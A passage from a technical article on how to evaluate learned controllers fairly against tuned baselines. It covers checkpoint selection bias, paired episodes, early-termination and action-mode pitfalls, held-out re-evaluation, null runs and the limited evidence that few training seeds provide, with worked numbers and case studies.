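If the checkpoints' true performance varies as much as the scoring noise, so that $\tau = s \approx 4.5$, the best score among 50 is about 14 units below the run's average. The chosen controller is only about 7 units better than a typical checkpoint, and the remaining half of the gap will disappear on fresh episodes.

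If the real differences between controllers stay the same but each evaluation uses only five episodes, the best score is 22.5 units below the average, while the chosen controller is really only 4.5 units better than average. Noisier evaluation therefore makes the best score look more impressive even though it leads to choosing a worse controller.

Rare failures make this worse. If one episode in 50 fails in the example, at a cost of 195 instead of 95, each failure raises a 20-episode mean by 5. The lowest of the 50 scores then almost always comes from an evaluation with no failures, so the chosen checkpoint appears never to fail, although it fails as often as the others.

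One remedy is to choose checkpoints by their worst episode. *For SALE* (Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues, 2023) does this in TD7, a learning algorithm that freezes the controller for several assessment episodes before it resumes training. TD7 replaces its saved checkpoint only if the new one has a better worst episode, which penalises unstable controllers. Assessment can stop as soon as one episode falls short, which saves time. The worst score from $n$ episodes does not estimate mean cost, so a researcher who chooses checkpoints this way needs a separate evaluation to report.

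### Reusing the same episodes

The derivation assumed fresh episodes for every checkpoint, but many researchers fix the start states and disturbances so that every checkpoint is tested on the same episodes. An unusually easy start state then raises every checkpoint's score and doesn't affect which one looks best.

Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the scores of two equally good checkpoints on the same episodes. Each error is then a part shared by all the checkpoints, with variance $\rho s^2$, plus a part of its own, with variance $(1-\rho)s^2$. Only the second part can make one checkpoint look better than another, so the selection bias falls to

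$$s\,\sqrt{1-\rho}\;m_K.$$

With $\rho = 0.75$ the bias in the invented example halves, from 10 to 5, and the controller appears to cost 92.

If the 20 fixed episodes are easier than average, every checkpoint's score is still too high. Using the same episodes for every training seed repeats this shared error in every run, so averaging over seeds doesn't remove it. Scoring the baseline on the same episodes removes part of the error from the measured improvement, if episodes that are easy for one controller are also easy for the other.

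Fixed episodes can also make an evaluation look more certain than it is. If the plant has no random disturbances and the controller is deterministic, the same checkpoint gets exactly the same score every time. But that score is still an average over only 20 start states, and the chosen checkpoint may do better on those 20 than on others. Stable-Baselines3 draws new start states for each evaluation by default, so its scores are noisier and the full bias applies.

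### Scoring under training conditions

In Stable-Baselines3's own example, the "separate test environment" is a second copy of the training task. Evaluation therefore doesn't disturb the training episodes, but it uses the same range of start states, sensor model and simplifications as training.

Suppose the training simulator starts every episode close to the target. This might lower the baseline's mean cost from 100 to 96 and the learned controller's from 97 to 90, a larger drop because the learned controller was trained on exactly these starts. Even a perfect evaluation under these conditions would measure an improvement of 6 instead of 3.

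Bastani and colleagues show how large such an error can get when assigning refugees to cities. They built a simulated data set in which no assignment rule could achieve higher employment than random assignment. They then learned a rule from the data and evaluated it in the usual way, with a model that predicts how each person would have fared in other cities. The estimated improvement was around 60%. They also prove that fitting separate models for learning and evaluation doesn't always help, because both can have the same systematic errors. Controllers have a similar problem when a policy exploits a flaw in the simulator and is then scored in another copy of it.

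A curriculum makes the training task harder as the controller improves. This causes a further problem if the evaluation uses the current difficulty. Early checkpoints are then tested on the easiest version of the task, so the "best" checkpoint may be one that had hardly begun to learn. A baseline tested on the full task would look worse by comparison. Evaluating every checkpoint at full difficulty avoids this.

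Normalisation statistics can distort a score in either direction. Many training programs rescale each measurement by its running mean and standard deviation before the network receives it, so those numbers are effectively part of the controller. The Stable-Baselines3 routine that saves periodic checkpoints stores these statistics only on request. Without them, a reloaded controller receives inputs on the wrong scale and can fail badly. An evaluation that recomputes the statistics from its own test episodes adjusts the controller to the test, which can raise the score.

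Rescaled rewards are a simpler source of error. According to Stable-Baselines3's *Evaluation Helper*, which documents the function that runs the test episodes, any layer of code that changes rewards or ends episodes early also changes the reported score. A normalised return cannot be compared with the cost of an LQR controller. The documentation recommends recording the raw values in the innermost layer, before other layers can modify them.

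### The bias towards short episodes

Researchers often run many simulators in parallel and stop the evaluation when a set number of episodes has finished. Short episodes finish first, so this method counts too many of them.

Suppose a researcher starts 100 simulators together and records the first 20 episodes to finish. One episode in ten fails at step 50, the others run to step 500, and a simulator starts a new episode whenever one ends. About ten episodes fail at step 50, and about one of their replacements fails at step 100. The rest of the 20 finish normally at step 500. About 11 of the 20 recorded episodes are therefore failures, so the measured failure rate is about 55% instead of 10%.

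Whether a bias toward short episodes raises or lowers the score depends on the task. For a walking robot that earns reward at every step, short episodes are falls with low returns, so the learned controller looks worse than it is. For a drone that has to reach a target, short episodes are the fast successes, so the controller looks better than it is. A baseline that runs in a single simulator does not have this bias.

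Stable-Baselines3 avoids the problem by dividing the episodes among the simulators in advance, "to remove bias", as its documentation puts it. Code in OpenRL, another reinforcement learning library, shows the rule. With $n$ episodes and $E$ simulators, simulator $i$ (counting from zero) runs

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n+i}{E} \right\rfloor$$

episodes. For 20 episodes on eight simulators, four run two episodes and four run three. The evaluation ends only when all of them have finished, however long that takes. With 100 simulators, 20 run one episode each and the other 80 run none.

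Early endings can also distort the choice of checkpoint, even when every episode counts equally. The issue report *Implicit assumption that episodes only finish once max_ep_steps is reached* warns that when each step adds a cost and failure ends the episode, choosing the best model by mean reward can favour controllers that fail as quickly as possible. If the mean cost of 97 in the invented example builds up evenly over 500 steps, a controller that fails at step 50 accumulates a cost of only about 10. Unless failure carries a penalty of about 90 or more, the callback will save that checkpoint as the best. The report suggests choosing by success rate instead, but notes that this does not suit tasks in which episodes never end early and the controller can succeed several times in each.

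### Errors in the other direction

In-loop scores can also make a learned controller look worse than it is. Many learning curves plot the returns of the training episodes themselves, and in those episodes the controller adds random variation to its inputs in order to explore. For the linear plant with quadratic cost, the price of exploration has an exact formula. If the controller is the optimal LQR controller plus random inputs with covariance $\Sigma$, the average cost per step rises by

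$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}\big((R + B^\top M B)\,\Sigma\big),$$

where $M$ is the solution of the Riccati equation. A researcher who compares a training curve with a baseline that runs without such noise understates the improvement.

The other common source of understatement is reporting the final checkpoint, because a controller can get worse late in training. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much this matters for PPO on seven simulated tasks, from landing a spacecraft to walking on two legs. They trained 30 seeds per task with tuned hyperparameters. They measured the true quality of every controller in each run on 500 fixed start states, which they did not use to choose among the controllers.

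Late decline is how far the current controller's performance has fallen below the best in its run, as a share of the gap between the run's best and average performance. A value of 0 means that the current controller is the best so far, and 1 means that it is no better than the average. The median ranged from 0.02 on the lander to 0.44 on Walker2d, a two-legged robot.

They then compared three rules for choosing a controller. The first is to use the final controller. The training rule is to use the one with the best average over the 50 most recent training episodes. The validation rule is to choose by scores on five separate episodes with fixed start states, run as often as possible within about 20% of the computing time spent on learning. The table shows how often one rule's choice was truly better than another's, excluding ties.

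| Comparison | Decline below 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.75 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation better than last | 66% | 95% | 100% |
| Validation better than training rule | 75% | 88% | 92% |
| Training rule better than last | 44% | 61% | 80% |

The training rule did little better than taking the last controller. The 50 episodes it averages include exploration noise, and some come from older controllers, so the average lags when the controller improves and can hide a sudden drop.

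The losses from choosing badly were usually moderate. Echevarrieta and colleagues divided each run into three phases, which gives 21 combinations of task and phase. They scored the chosen controller's true return on a scale from 0 for the run's worst controller to 1 for its best. The median score was above 0.75 in 20 of the 21 combinations when they chose the last controller, and in all 21 when they chose by validation. This was true for validation even though they compared it with the best controller the run could have found by spending the validation time on more training. They picked the settings for the training and validation rules by their results on these same runs, which favours both rules a little, although the results were not very sensitive to the settings.

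Five episodes were enough to choose a controller well. Rankings of a run's controllers based on five start states had average correlations between 0.84 and 0.98 with rankings based on 500. Part of that agreement comes from nearly untrained controllers, which are easy to tell apart from good ones. Using more episodes per evaluation did not always help, because a fixed computing budget then covers fewer controllers and good ones are missed.

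These results support using validation scores to choose a checkpoint, but not reporting those same scores as the checkpoint's performance. Echevarrieta and colleagues selected each controller by its five-episode score, then judged the choice by its 500-episode score. The five-episode score of the chosen controller still has the selection bias derived above.

### Best and last checkpoints on a simulated humanoid

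In *BiGym 2.0*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of checkpoint changes a result. Their benchmark uses a simulated humanoid robot that does household tasks such as moving plates and closing a dishwasher. They trained controllers with several methods, three runs per task, and tested each saved checkpoint on the same 100 episodes. They decided in advance to report the mean success rate of the last five checkpoints, and for comparison they also give the score of the best of each run's roughly 20 checkpoints.

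The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over nine tasks. ACT and Diffusion Policy learn by imitating human demonstrations, while CQN-AS and DEAS are reinforcement learning methods that also use demonstrations. The last column leaves out the dishwasher-closing task.

| Method | Best checkpoint | Last five | Gap | Gap without dishwasher closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 74.0 | 67.9 | 6.1 | 6.0 |
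| Diffusion Policy | 61.1 | 55.7 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| CQN-AS | 59.0 | 50.3 | 8.7 | 7.0 |
| DEAS | 54.4 | 40.8 | 13.6 | 6.6 |

Luck alone could produce gaps of this size. A controller that succeeds 55% of the time has a standard error of 5 points over 100 episodes, and the best of 20 such scores is on average about 9 points too high. In the nine cases where the last-five score was between 45% and 65%, the gap averaged 9.5 points. But every checkpoint faced the same 100 episodes, which should reduce the chance variation between their scores, so real differences between checkpoints probably account for some of the gap. On a reaching task that ACT solved 81% of the time, the gap was only 2.7 points, whereas independent scores would have produced a gap of about 7.

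On the dishwasher-closing task, DEAS averaged 97.0% at its best checkpoints and 27.2% over the last five, a gap too large for sampling noise to explain. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to a real decline late in training. The task always starts from the same state, so its 100 episodes are nearly repeats, and a small change in the controller can turn success into failure on almost all of them. Neither average alone describes DEAS well on this task. Training produced a controller that closes the dishwasher, but a user who took the final checkpoint would probably not get it.

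The choice of rule can also change which method ranks higher. On the task of moving a single plate, ACT beats Diffusion Policy by best checkpoint, 70.0% to 67.3%, but trails it by the last five checkpoints, 60.1% to 61.7%. Over all nine tasks, the four methods rank in the same order under both rules.

The benchmark also includes control programs without learned components, written for the same tasks by two AI coding agents, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Zhang and colleagues scored each finished program once, on 100 episodes that the agent had never seen. Like PID controllers, these programs have no training checkpoints, so choosing the best checkpoint cannot inflate their scores. Astra's programs averaged 65% and Opus's 61%.

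Under the last-five rule, ACT is 3 points ahead of Astra's programs and Diffusion Policy is 5 points behind Opus's. If Zhang and colleagues had reported the best checkpoints instead, ACT's lead would have been 9 points and Diffusion Policy would have tied with Opus's programs.

The last-five rule averages over five controllers although a user would install only one, and it lowers the score of a method that declines late in training even if a validation test would have detected the decline. Choosing the checkpoint on one set of episodes and scoring it on another avoids both problems and still removes the selection bias. Several published results shrank when researchers did this with saved checkpoints after training.

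## Re-evaluating saved checkpoints after training

Offline re-evaluation takes little compute because it needs no new training. The quadrotor policy described earlier learned from 200 million simulated steps, and 1,000 test episodes of 500 steps each would have added 0.25% more steps.

### The procedure

1. Freeze the checkpoints, along with any normalisation statistics the network needs, and write down the rule for choosing among them.
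2. Apply the rule to a set of selection episodes and lock the choice. The scores logged during training can serve for this step.
3. Draw new episode seeds that played no part in training, tuning or selection.
4. Run the chosen checkpoint and the tuned baseline on these new episodes, with the sensor noise, disturbances, episode length and action mode of real use. The action mode is the way the program turns the network's output into an input to the plant.
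5. Subtract the two costs episode by episode, and report the mean difference with a confidence interval.

In the invented example, the best of 50 logged scores was about 87. Re-evaluating the chosen controller on 1,000 fresh episodes gives a score with a standard error of $20/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.63$, so its measured cost is close to its true value, which is about 97 in a typical training run. The improvement over the tuned baseline falls from 13 units to about 3.

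The choice of checkpoint has to stay fixed after re-evaluation. A researcher who dislikes the new score and tries four more checkpoints on the same 1,000 episodes is using those episodes for selection. If the five controllers are equally good, the best of their scores is about 0.7 units too low. This bias is far smaller than the one in the training log, but it is still a quarter of the true improvement.

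Classical controllers should also be tuned and compared on separate conditions. *Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies* (2026), a study of flow control, chose the gain of a hand-designed control law on three flow conditions and compared all controllers on eight others. The law reduced the objective by 16.0%. PPO, evaluated using only the final checkpoint of each of its three training runs, reduced it by 1.5 percentage points more. Neither figure is the best of several scores on the test conditions.

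The seeds used to re-evaluate checkpoints must also differ from those used to generate the training data. In the household-robot benchmark BiGym 2.0, Zhang and colleagues kept the evaluation seeds separate from the seeds of the human demonstrations.

### How many episodes, and why to pair them

The standard error of a success rate measured on $n$ test samples is at most $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training language-model agents, gives the 95% margins as ±16.3 percentage points for 36 samples and ±4.4 for 500. It recommends 500 samples for choosing a checkpoint and 1,000 for publishing small differences. The team's headline numbers fell by 7 to 11 points when they measured them properly.

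Running both controllers on the same episodes can make the comparison more precise. If $\sigma_L$ and $\sigma_B$ are the standard deviations of the learned controller's and the baseline's cost between episodes, and $\sigma_{LB}$ is the covariance of their costs on the same episode, the variance of the mean difference over $n$ episodes is

$$\frac{\sigma_L^2+\sigma_B^2-2\sigma_{LB}}{n}.$$

*FlowCred* (2026) derives this formula for video generators that share random seeds. The covariance term is zero when the two sides use separate episodes. In the invented example both standard deviations are 20, so if the costs have correlation $r$, the standard error of the improvement is $20\sqrt{2(1-r)/n}$. For 1,000 episodes this is 0.89 without correlation and 0.45 with $r = 0.75$. At that correlation, pairing reduces the standard error as much as running four times as many episodes.

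*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) tests pairing on an economic simulation and finds that it helps when the outcomes under shared seeds are positively correlated, and that without correlation it is equivalent to an unpaired comparison. Pairing also requires that both controllers face the same disturbances. If the simulator draws its wind gusts from the same stream of random numbers as the policy's sampled actions, sampling an action changes every later gust, and the two runs share only their start state.

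Running hundreds of checkpoints on many episodes each can take a lot of computing time, so researchers sometimes screen them first. *Sharing Corrections across Tasks* (2026), on robot manipulation, had 181 candidate checkpoints, and testing them all on four tasks with 100 scenarios each would have taken 72,400 runs. Screening on a smaller set and testing only six finalists on all four tasks cut this to 7,980. But the paper reports the winner's score from the same runs that selected it, and it states that its confidence intervals correct neither for this selection nor for variation between training seeds. Checkpoints can differ by less than one percentage point, as when one had a net three fewer successes than an earlier one over the four tasks. Running the winner alone on a few hundred new episodes would have removed the selection bias.

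### A lunar lander whose lead shrank

LunarLander is a small simulated task in which a controller fires one of three engines, or none, to land a spacecraft on a pad. *Predicting Closed-Loop Performance of Latent World Models* (Smolyanskiy, 2026) compared two policies that learned this task with the same algorithm. One learned in the simulator, and the other learned inside a world model, a neural network trained on 872 human-flown landings to predict the next state and reward. The first version of the paper reported that the world-model policy beat the other by about 24.5 points of return and needed about 65 times fewer interactions with the simulator.

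Each policy was the best of 20 checkpoints, and its reported score came from the same episodes used to choose it. In a revision, Smolyanskiy ran both chosen checkpoints on 100 new episodes.

| | World-model policy | Simulator-trained policy | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection episodes | 217.5 | 193.0 | 24.4 |
| Held-out episodes | 189.5 | 183.7 | 5.9 |

The 95% interval for the held-out lead runs from −23.6 to +32.2. Smolyanskiy withdrew the claim of superiority and now says that the world-model policy matches the other policy with far fewer interactions. This result is weaker but still useful where data from the real plant are expensive.

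Choosing among 20 checkpoints for each policy inflated one score by 28 points and the other by 9, so equal numbers of checkpoints do not guarantee that the bias cancels. The bias grows with the spread of returns between episodes, and the world-model policy probably had the wider spread. On the held-out episodes it made both more near-perfect landings (70 against 49) and more catastrophic ones (5 against 1). With only one selection per policy, chance could also explain the difference in inflation.

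The interval is consistent with a sizeable lead in either direction. Its width implies that the per-episode difference in return has a standard deviation of about 142. If the true lead is 5.9 points, distinguishing it from zero would take more than 2,000 episodes, which is feasible for a simulator this simple.

The comparison also put the world-model policy at a disadvantage by capping its episodes at 600 steps, while the other policy had 1,000. A lander still descending when time runs out does not collect the landing bonus. With 1,000 steps for both, the world-model policy scored 196.6 and led by 13 points, still within the noise. The caps do not explain the drop from 24 points to 6, because Smolyanskiy kept the same unequal caps on the held-out episodes.

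### The action mode can matter more than the training

Many policies output a probability for each possible action. The program can sample from these probabilities or always take the most likely action, and the same weights can behave very differently in the two modes.

Smolyanskiy trained a lander policy to copy the human pilots. Over 20 episodes it averaged +185.6 with sampled actions and −190.2 with the most likely action. The pilots had controlled their descent by firing the main engine in bursts, on 42% of the steps of successful landings, and the policy learned this as a probability of firing. If the program always takes the most likely action, the engine stays on continuously when that probability is 0.55, instead of firing on about 55% of steps.

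Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, found the same problem in a policy that other papers use as a baseline. CAGE Challenge 4 is a benchmark in which a learned controller defends a simulated computer network against an attacker, and KEEP is one of two defenders with published checkpoints. On the same 100 episodes, KEEP scored −187.3 when it sampled its actions and −552.2 when it always took the most likely one. A paper that ran KEEP the second way could report an improvement of several hundred points for a new method that is no better than KEEP with sampled actions.

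Sampling actions from the policy also weakens pairing. The benchmark's evaluation script fixes the random numbers of the network and the attacker, but not those of the policy. When Rice and colleagues ran KEEP several times on the same 100 scenarios, 89% of the variance in episode scores came from the policy's sampling and 11% from the scenarios. The correlation between two copies of KEEP on the same scenario is therefore about 0.11, and pairing reduces the standard error of their difference by about 6%. The average over 100 episodes has a standard error of 6.3 points, which is larger than the 4.65-point gap between the top two entries on the benchmark's leaderboard.

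### A compressed robot policy

Jia (2026), in *Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse*, compressed a 12-layer robot policy, the teacher, into an 8-layer student. The teacher is the baseline here. The task was to make a simulated arm put an aubergine in a basket. The student failed in all 72 test episodes, while the teacher succeeded in 40. Jia repaired the student by training it further, with half of every batch taken from the teacher's successful runs in the same simulator.

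Jia used 12 starting layouts with three sampling seeds each, or 36 episodes, to choose among the repaired student's checkpoints. Jia held out another 12 layouts, also with three seeds each, until the choice was final. The table gives successes out of 36.

| Policy | Selection layouts | Held-out layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 19 | 17 |
| Student, step 6,000 | 20 | 20 |
| Student, step 8,000 (chosen) | 24 | 18 |
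| Student, step 10,000 | 20 | 21 |

The student's lead over the teacher fell from five episodes to one. Jia reports the student's score of 18 and describes it as on par with the teacher. The checkpoint at step 10,000 scored 21 on the held-out layouts, but reporting that score would have meant using the test episodes to select the checkpoint.

Besides luck, the drop may come from overlap between the training and selection layouts. Jia's repair used teacher runs from the same layouts as the selection episodes, so the student had trained on the scenes used to choose its checkpoint. In the decomposition, the part of the drop due to this overlap belongs to $M$, the mismatch between scoring and use, and the part due to luck in the best score belongs to $C$. Held-out layouts remove both, while fresh sampling seeds on the old layouts would have removed only $C$.

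With 36 episodes per policy, the margin of error on the difference in success rate is about ±23 percentage points, so either policy could be considerably better despite the reported "parity". The real uncertainty may be larger because the three seeds for each layout share a scene. Two identical runs of the teacher on 24 episodes gave 15 and 14 successes, which Jia attributes to rounding differences on the GPU.

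### Why the plant has to run again

Judging checkpoints on recorded data would take less computation, but both of these studies show how that can fail. Jia's unrepaired student passed every check on recorded data. Its accuracy in predicting the gripper's action was 0.996 of the teacher's, and its error in the direction of movement was the same. Yet it never got the object to the basket, probably because small errors in its actions led it into states that the recordings did not cover. The first 24 runs in the simulator were enough to expose the failure, as the student succeeded in none and the teacher in 15.

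Smolyanskiy's original paper proposed a statistic for finding good checkpoints, computed from only the world model and recorded data. In one training run, it correlated at −0.71 with the return from planning with that model. Across further runs, the correlation ranged from −0.71 to +0.79. Smolyanskiy then screened 108 candidate statistics on 17 runs. The best had an absolute correlation of 0.82, no better than the strongest result expected by chance from that many candidates. On 12 new runs, that statistic's correlations were −0.17 and −0.09. Choosing a metric because it worked best on a few runs creates the same bias as choosing a checkpoint that way.

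### When selection favours the baseline

Re-scoring saved checkpoints does not always shrink a result. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) proposes a way to choose where in a solution to branch off alternative attempts when training language models on mathematics and programming by reinforcement learning. It compares two versions of the method with two baselines on three models and both subjects, for a total of 24 training runs. The main results use each run's best checkpoint by average validation score.

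The researchers recomputed the results under two other rules. One takes the best checkpoint separately for each benchmark, which is more generous because a single row of results can come from several models. The other takes the checkpoint at a fixed number of training steps, so scores don't influence the choice. Compared with the fixed rule, the more generous one helped the baselines slightly more, raising them by 1.98 points on average and the new method by 1.71. The new method kept its lead in mathematics on all three models under every rule, but the rule changed which method led in several comparisons with gaps of less than a point.

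This check re-selects from logged scores, since the researchers had not saved checkpoints for some of the mathematics runs and could not have run those models again. The fixed rule removes selection bias, but the logged scores are still noisy. The check therefore shows that picking peak scores did not create the reported lead, though it does not establish what the lead would be on new problems.

Rice and colleagues found a larger case in their own work. They had measured how much a supervisory rule improves the other published defender, H-MARL, against a harsher attacker, using one evaluation of H-MARL alone as the control. Five more evaluations showed that this control had by chance scored the highest of the six, 40 points above their average. The rule's improvement over that average was 455 points, not the 415 first measured.

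### The null run

In a null run, an unchanged controller goes through the whole evaluation and selection procedure, so any measured improvement is an artefact.

In the invented example, the researcher scores the tuned baseline 50 times, using 20 fresh episodes each time, and keeps the lowest score. That score is about 90, which makes the baseline look 10 units better than it is. Repeating this procedure gives a spread of about 2. A reported improvement of 13 units is therefore only a little larger than the apparent improvement from selection alone.

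Subtracting the 10 from the 13 gives the right answer here only because all checkpoints are equally good. If real differences between checkpoints are as large as the scoring noise, luck contributes about 7 units, and subtracting 10 would overcorrect. The null run is useful for detecting bias in a procedure, but offline re-evaluation is better for measuring the improvement.

A null run also reveals differences between two evaluation programs. The same controller should get the same score, within the noise, in the program used for the learned controller and the one used for the baseline. In the lander study, the longer episode cap alone raised the same policy's score by 7 points.

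*Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) makes the most thorough use of null runs, in a study of which problems language models learn or forget when they train on their own answers. When the researchers tested a frozen model twice on 200 mathematics problems, with one answer per problem, it appeared to learn six and forget nine. When they instead judged each problem by its success rate over 128 attempts, the frozen model appeared to forget one and learn none.

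Xu and colleagues also checked a published measure of new ability, which counts problems that a model never solved in 128 attempts before training but solved at least once afterwards. Of the 25 problems that the frozen model never solved at first, it later solved 7, or 28%, each with a single lucky answer. Requiring two correct answers reduced the false rate to zero, but only in that one comparison. The researchers had eleven independent evaluations of the untrained model, one from the start of each experiment, which made 110 ordered before-and-after pairs. Across all the pairs, the same rule gave a false rate of 5.8%. With four evaluations, the estimate could fall anywhere from 2.2% to 9.8%, and nine were needed to bring it within two percentage points.

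The null run also needs as many evaluations as the trained models. On a larger set of problems, a frozen model evaluated twice appeared to learn four problems and forget five. When it was evaluated four times, as the trained models were, it typically appeared to learn ten and forget eight.

The replicates that each experiment provides at its start are less useful for controllers, because the scores of an untrained network that knocks over the pole immediately vary far less than those of a trained controller. These replicates do help when researchers fine-tune a controller that already works. Otherwise, the tuned baseline and a late checkpoint are the natural choices for a null run.

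On CAGE 4, Rice and colleagues compared copies of KEEP that differed only in the random numbers used to sample actions. Over the same 100 episodes, the copies' averages differed by up to 14.9 points. In one pair, one copy beat the other in 66 of the 100 episodes, a difference that would be significant under a standard sign test.

### What a saved checkpoint leaves out

Re-evaluating a saved checkpoint measures that controller's performance, but the weights file does not record how the researchers got it. A reader who downloads the weights usually cannot tell whether they are the final weights from the run or the best-scoring ones.

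Re-evaluating a saved checkpoint also doesn't reveal how many runs were discarded. If the researcher in the invented example trains ten controllers and publishes the one with the lowest true cost, that cost will be about 92.4 on average. Testing the published controller on fresh episodes will confirm its cost, even though a typical training run gives 97.

In the CAGE 4 audit, Rice and colleagues ran KEEP's published checkpoint with four sampling seeds and got an average score of −191.3, with a 95% interval from −202.6 to −180.1. The published score of −193.7 lies inside that interval, so the checkpoint's score reproduces.

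Reproducing the training was harder. KEEP's repository records neither how long the checkpoint trained nor how the researchers chose it. The paper describes a million training episodes, the released program defaults to 500,000, and according to a comment in the code, the policy stops improving at around 50,000. The program also leaves some of its randomness unseeded and builds a slightly smaller network than the one in the checkpoint. Rice and colleagues fixed both problems and trained three new policies for the length given in the comment. The new policies scored −316.7, −218.7 and −190.0.

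One of the three retrained policies matched the released checkpoint, and the other two fell short of it by 27 and 125 points. The released checkpoint could be the ordinary result of a longer run, since two of the new policies were still improving when training stopped, or it could be the best of several runs. The file doesn't indicate which. Comparing a new method with the released checkpoint therefore compares it with one particular policy, and a method that scores lower may still be better than a typical run of KEEP's training program.

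Even the same training seed may not reproduce a run. In Smolyanskiy's study, a world model collapsed late in training on one type of graphics processor, and planning with its last ten checkpoints gave an average return of −31.9. The same seed and configuration gave +157.6 on another type of processor.

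## What five or ten training seeds can establish

Re-scoring a checkpoint measures one controller, but recommending a training method is a claim about the controllers that other people's training runs will produce. Those controllers can differ as widely as Rice and colleagues' three retrained policies did, so the number of training seeds limits what a study can establish about the method.

### Two kinds of spread

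Let $\sigma_s$ be the standard deviation of the true mean cost between training seeds, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the cost between episodes of one controller. If a researcher trains $n$ controllers and tests each on its own $m$ episodes, the variance of the overall mean is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_s^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\right).$$

Extra episodes shrink only the second term, so the variance never falls below $\sigma_s^2/n$.

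In the invented example, $\sigma_s = 3$ and $\sigma = 20$. One controller tested on 5,000 episodes gives an estimate of the method's mean cost with a standard error of 3.0. Five controllers tested on 1,000 episodes each reduce the standard error to 1.37 with the same amount of testing. Testing each of the five on 100,000 episodes only reduces it to 1.34.

The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed computing budget. If one training run costs as much as $k$ test episodes, the variance is lowest at

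$$m = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma_s}\sqrt{k}.$$

Training the quadrotor policy took as many steps as 400,000 test episodes. Given the spreads in the invented example, the best $m$ is about 4,200 test episodes per seed, which adds about 1% to the total steps. Any further steps are better used to train another seed.

In Kunapuli and colleagues' tests on the drone with an arm, the geometric controller's mean reward is 0.17 higher than the learned controller's. With 1,000 flights per controller, the standard error of each mean is only about 0.04, so the lead is probably not due to variation between flights. But if all the learned controller's flights used a single trained policy, a second training run could reverse the result.

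### Thirty-two runs from four seeds

*Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies*, the flow-control study, reports several results that differ greatly between the two units. In one task, the controller rotates a cylinder in a stream to reduce a mixture of drag and lift. One learned controller reduced this objective by 3.33%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 over 32 simulated runs. Those runs come from four training seeds, each tested from the same eight starting flows, and the researchers state that the runs are not independent.

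In another task, with three cylinders, the four seeds for one version of the training method achieved average reductions of 11.35%, 10.44%, 4.98% and 9.95%. The 32 individual runs ranged from 4.97% to 11.38%, barely wider than the range of the four averages, so the starting flow made almost no difference. Treating all 32 runs as independent would give a mean of 9.2% with a 95% margin of about 0.9 percentage points, whereas the four seed averages give the same mean with a margin of about 4.5 points.

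On the single cylinder, the researchers also compared PPO with a simple two-constant feedback law. The law reduced the objective by 3.83%. Three PPO seeds, each tested from four starting flows, gave reductions of 2.83%, 2.08% and −4.30%, an average of 0.2%. The law's lead is therefore 3.6 points. Treating the 12 PPO runs as independent would give a margin of about ±2.3 points, making the difference significant. The researchers instead treated the seed as the unit, which gives a 95% interval of −6.10 to 13.35 points, and concluded that the difference is not significant.

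Even a simple controller depends on a training seed if any part of it was learned. The feedback law does, because the researchers fitted one of its constants, a phase angle, to a learned model of the flow. When they repeated the whole procedure with three seeds, the angle came out at 143.5°, 164.3° and 146.0°. They estimate that this spread changes the reduction by 0.8 to 1.0 points, which is six to seven times the spread across starting flows reported with the law's score.

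### What a given number of seeds can show

An analytic baseline needs no training, so a researcher can run enough episodes to know its mean cost almost exactly. Each training seed then gives one improvement, $d_i = J_B - J_i$, where $J_i$ is the mean cost of the controller from seed $i$. The 95% interval for the average improvement is

$$\bar d \pm t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the $d_i$ and $t_{n-1}$ comes from Student's t-distribution. That distribution is wider than the normal one because the researcher has to estimate $s$ from the same few seeds.

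The table shows what different numbers of seeds can achieve. The second and third columns are in units of the standard deviation between seeds.

| Seeds | Half-width of the 95% interval | Improvement detected four times in five | Smallest possible sign-test p | Failure rate not ruled out if no run failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.48 | 3.3 | 0.25 | 63% |
| 5 | 1.24 | 1.7 | 0.0625 | 45% |
| 10 | 0.72 | 1.0 | 0.002 | 26% |
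| 20 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.000002 | 14% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.28 | practically 0 | 3% |

The sign test only counts how many seeds beat the baseline. If there is no true difference, each seed is equally likely to beat the baseline or lose to it, and all $n$ fall on the same side with probability $2\times0.5^n$. With five seeds this is 0.0625, so the result misses the usual 5% threshold even if all five beat the baseline. The last column concerns training runs that fail outright. If a share $p$ of runs fails, the probability that none of $n$ runs fails is $(1-p)^n$, and the column gives the $p$ at which that probability drops to 5%. Five successful runs are therefore compatible with a method that fails almost half the time.

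In the invented example, with 1,000 episodes per seed, five seeds typically give an improvement of 3 ± 3.8 and ten seeds give 3 ± 2.2. Statistical power is the probability that a study finds a significant difference when there is one. Here it is about 0.18 with three seeds, 0.4 with five and 0.8 with ten, so a study with five seeds will miss the improvement more often than not.

Studies that do detect the improvement will tend to exaggerate it. With five seeds, the result is significant only if the measured improvement happens to be large or the seeds happen to agree closely, and the significant results average about 4.0 units instead of the true 3. If journals and authors prefer significant results, the published figure will be about a third too high, even if every study is conducted honestly with a well-tuned baseline.

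A few seeds are enough to make a large error statistically significant. With three seeds, the apparent 13-unit improvement over the untuned baseline is significant about 93% of the time.

### Intervals that are too narrow

Many papers compute the interval with 1.96, the value for a normal distribution, instead of $t_{n-1}$, which is 2.78 for five seeds and 2.26 for ten. If the scores are normally distributed, using 1.96 produces a "95%" interval that contains the true mean about 81% of the time with three seeds, 88% with five and 92% with ten.

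The bootstrap, a popular alternative, draws many new samples with replacement from the observed scores and takes the range that covers the middle 95% of their means. It makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution but needs enough seeds to represent it. With very few seeds, its intervals are even narrower than those computed with 1.96, because the resampled scores vary less than the population. These intervals contain the true mean roughly 85% of the time with five seeds and 90% with ten.

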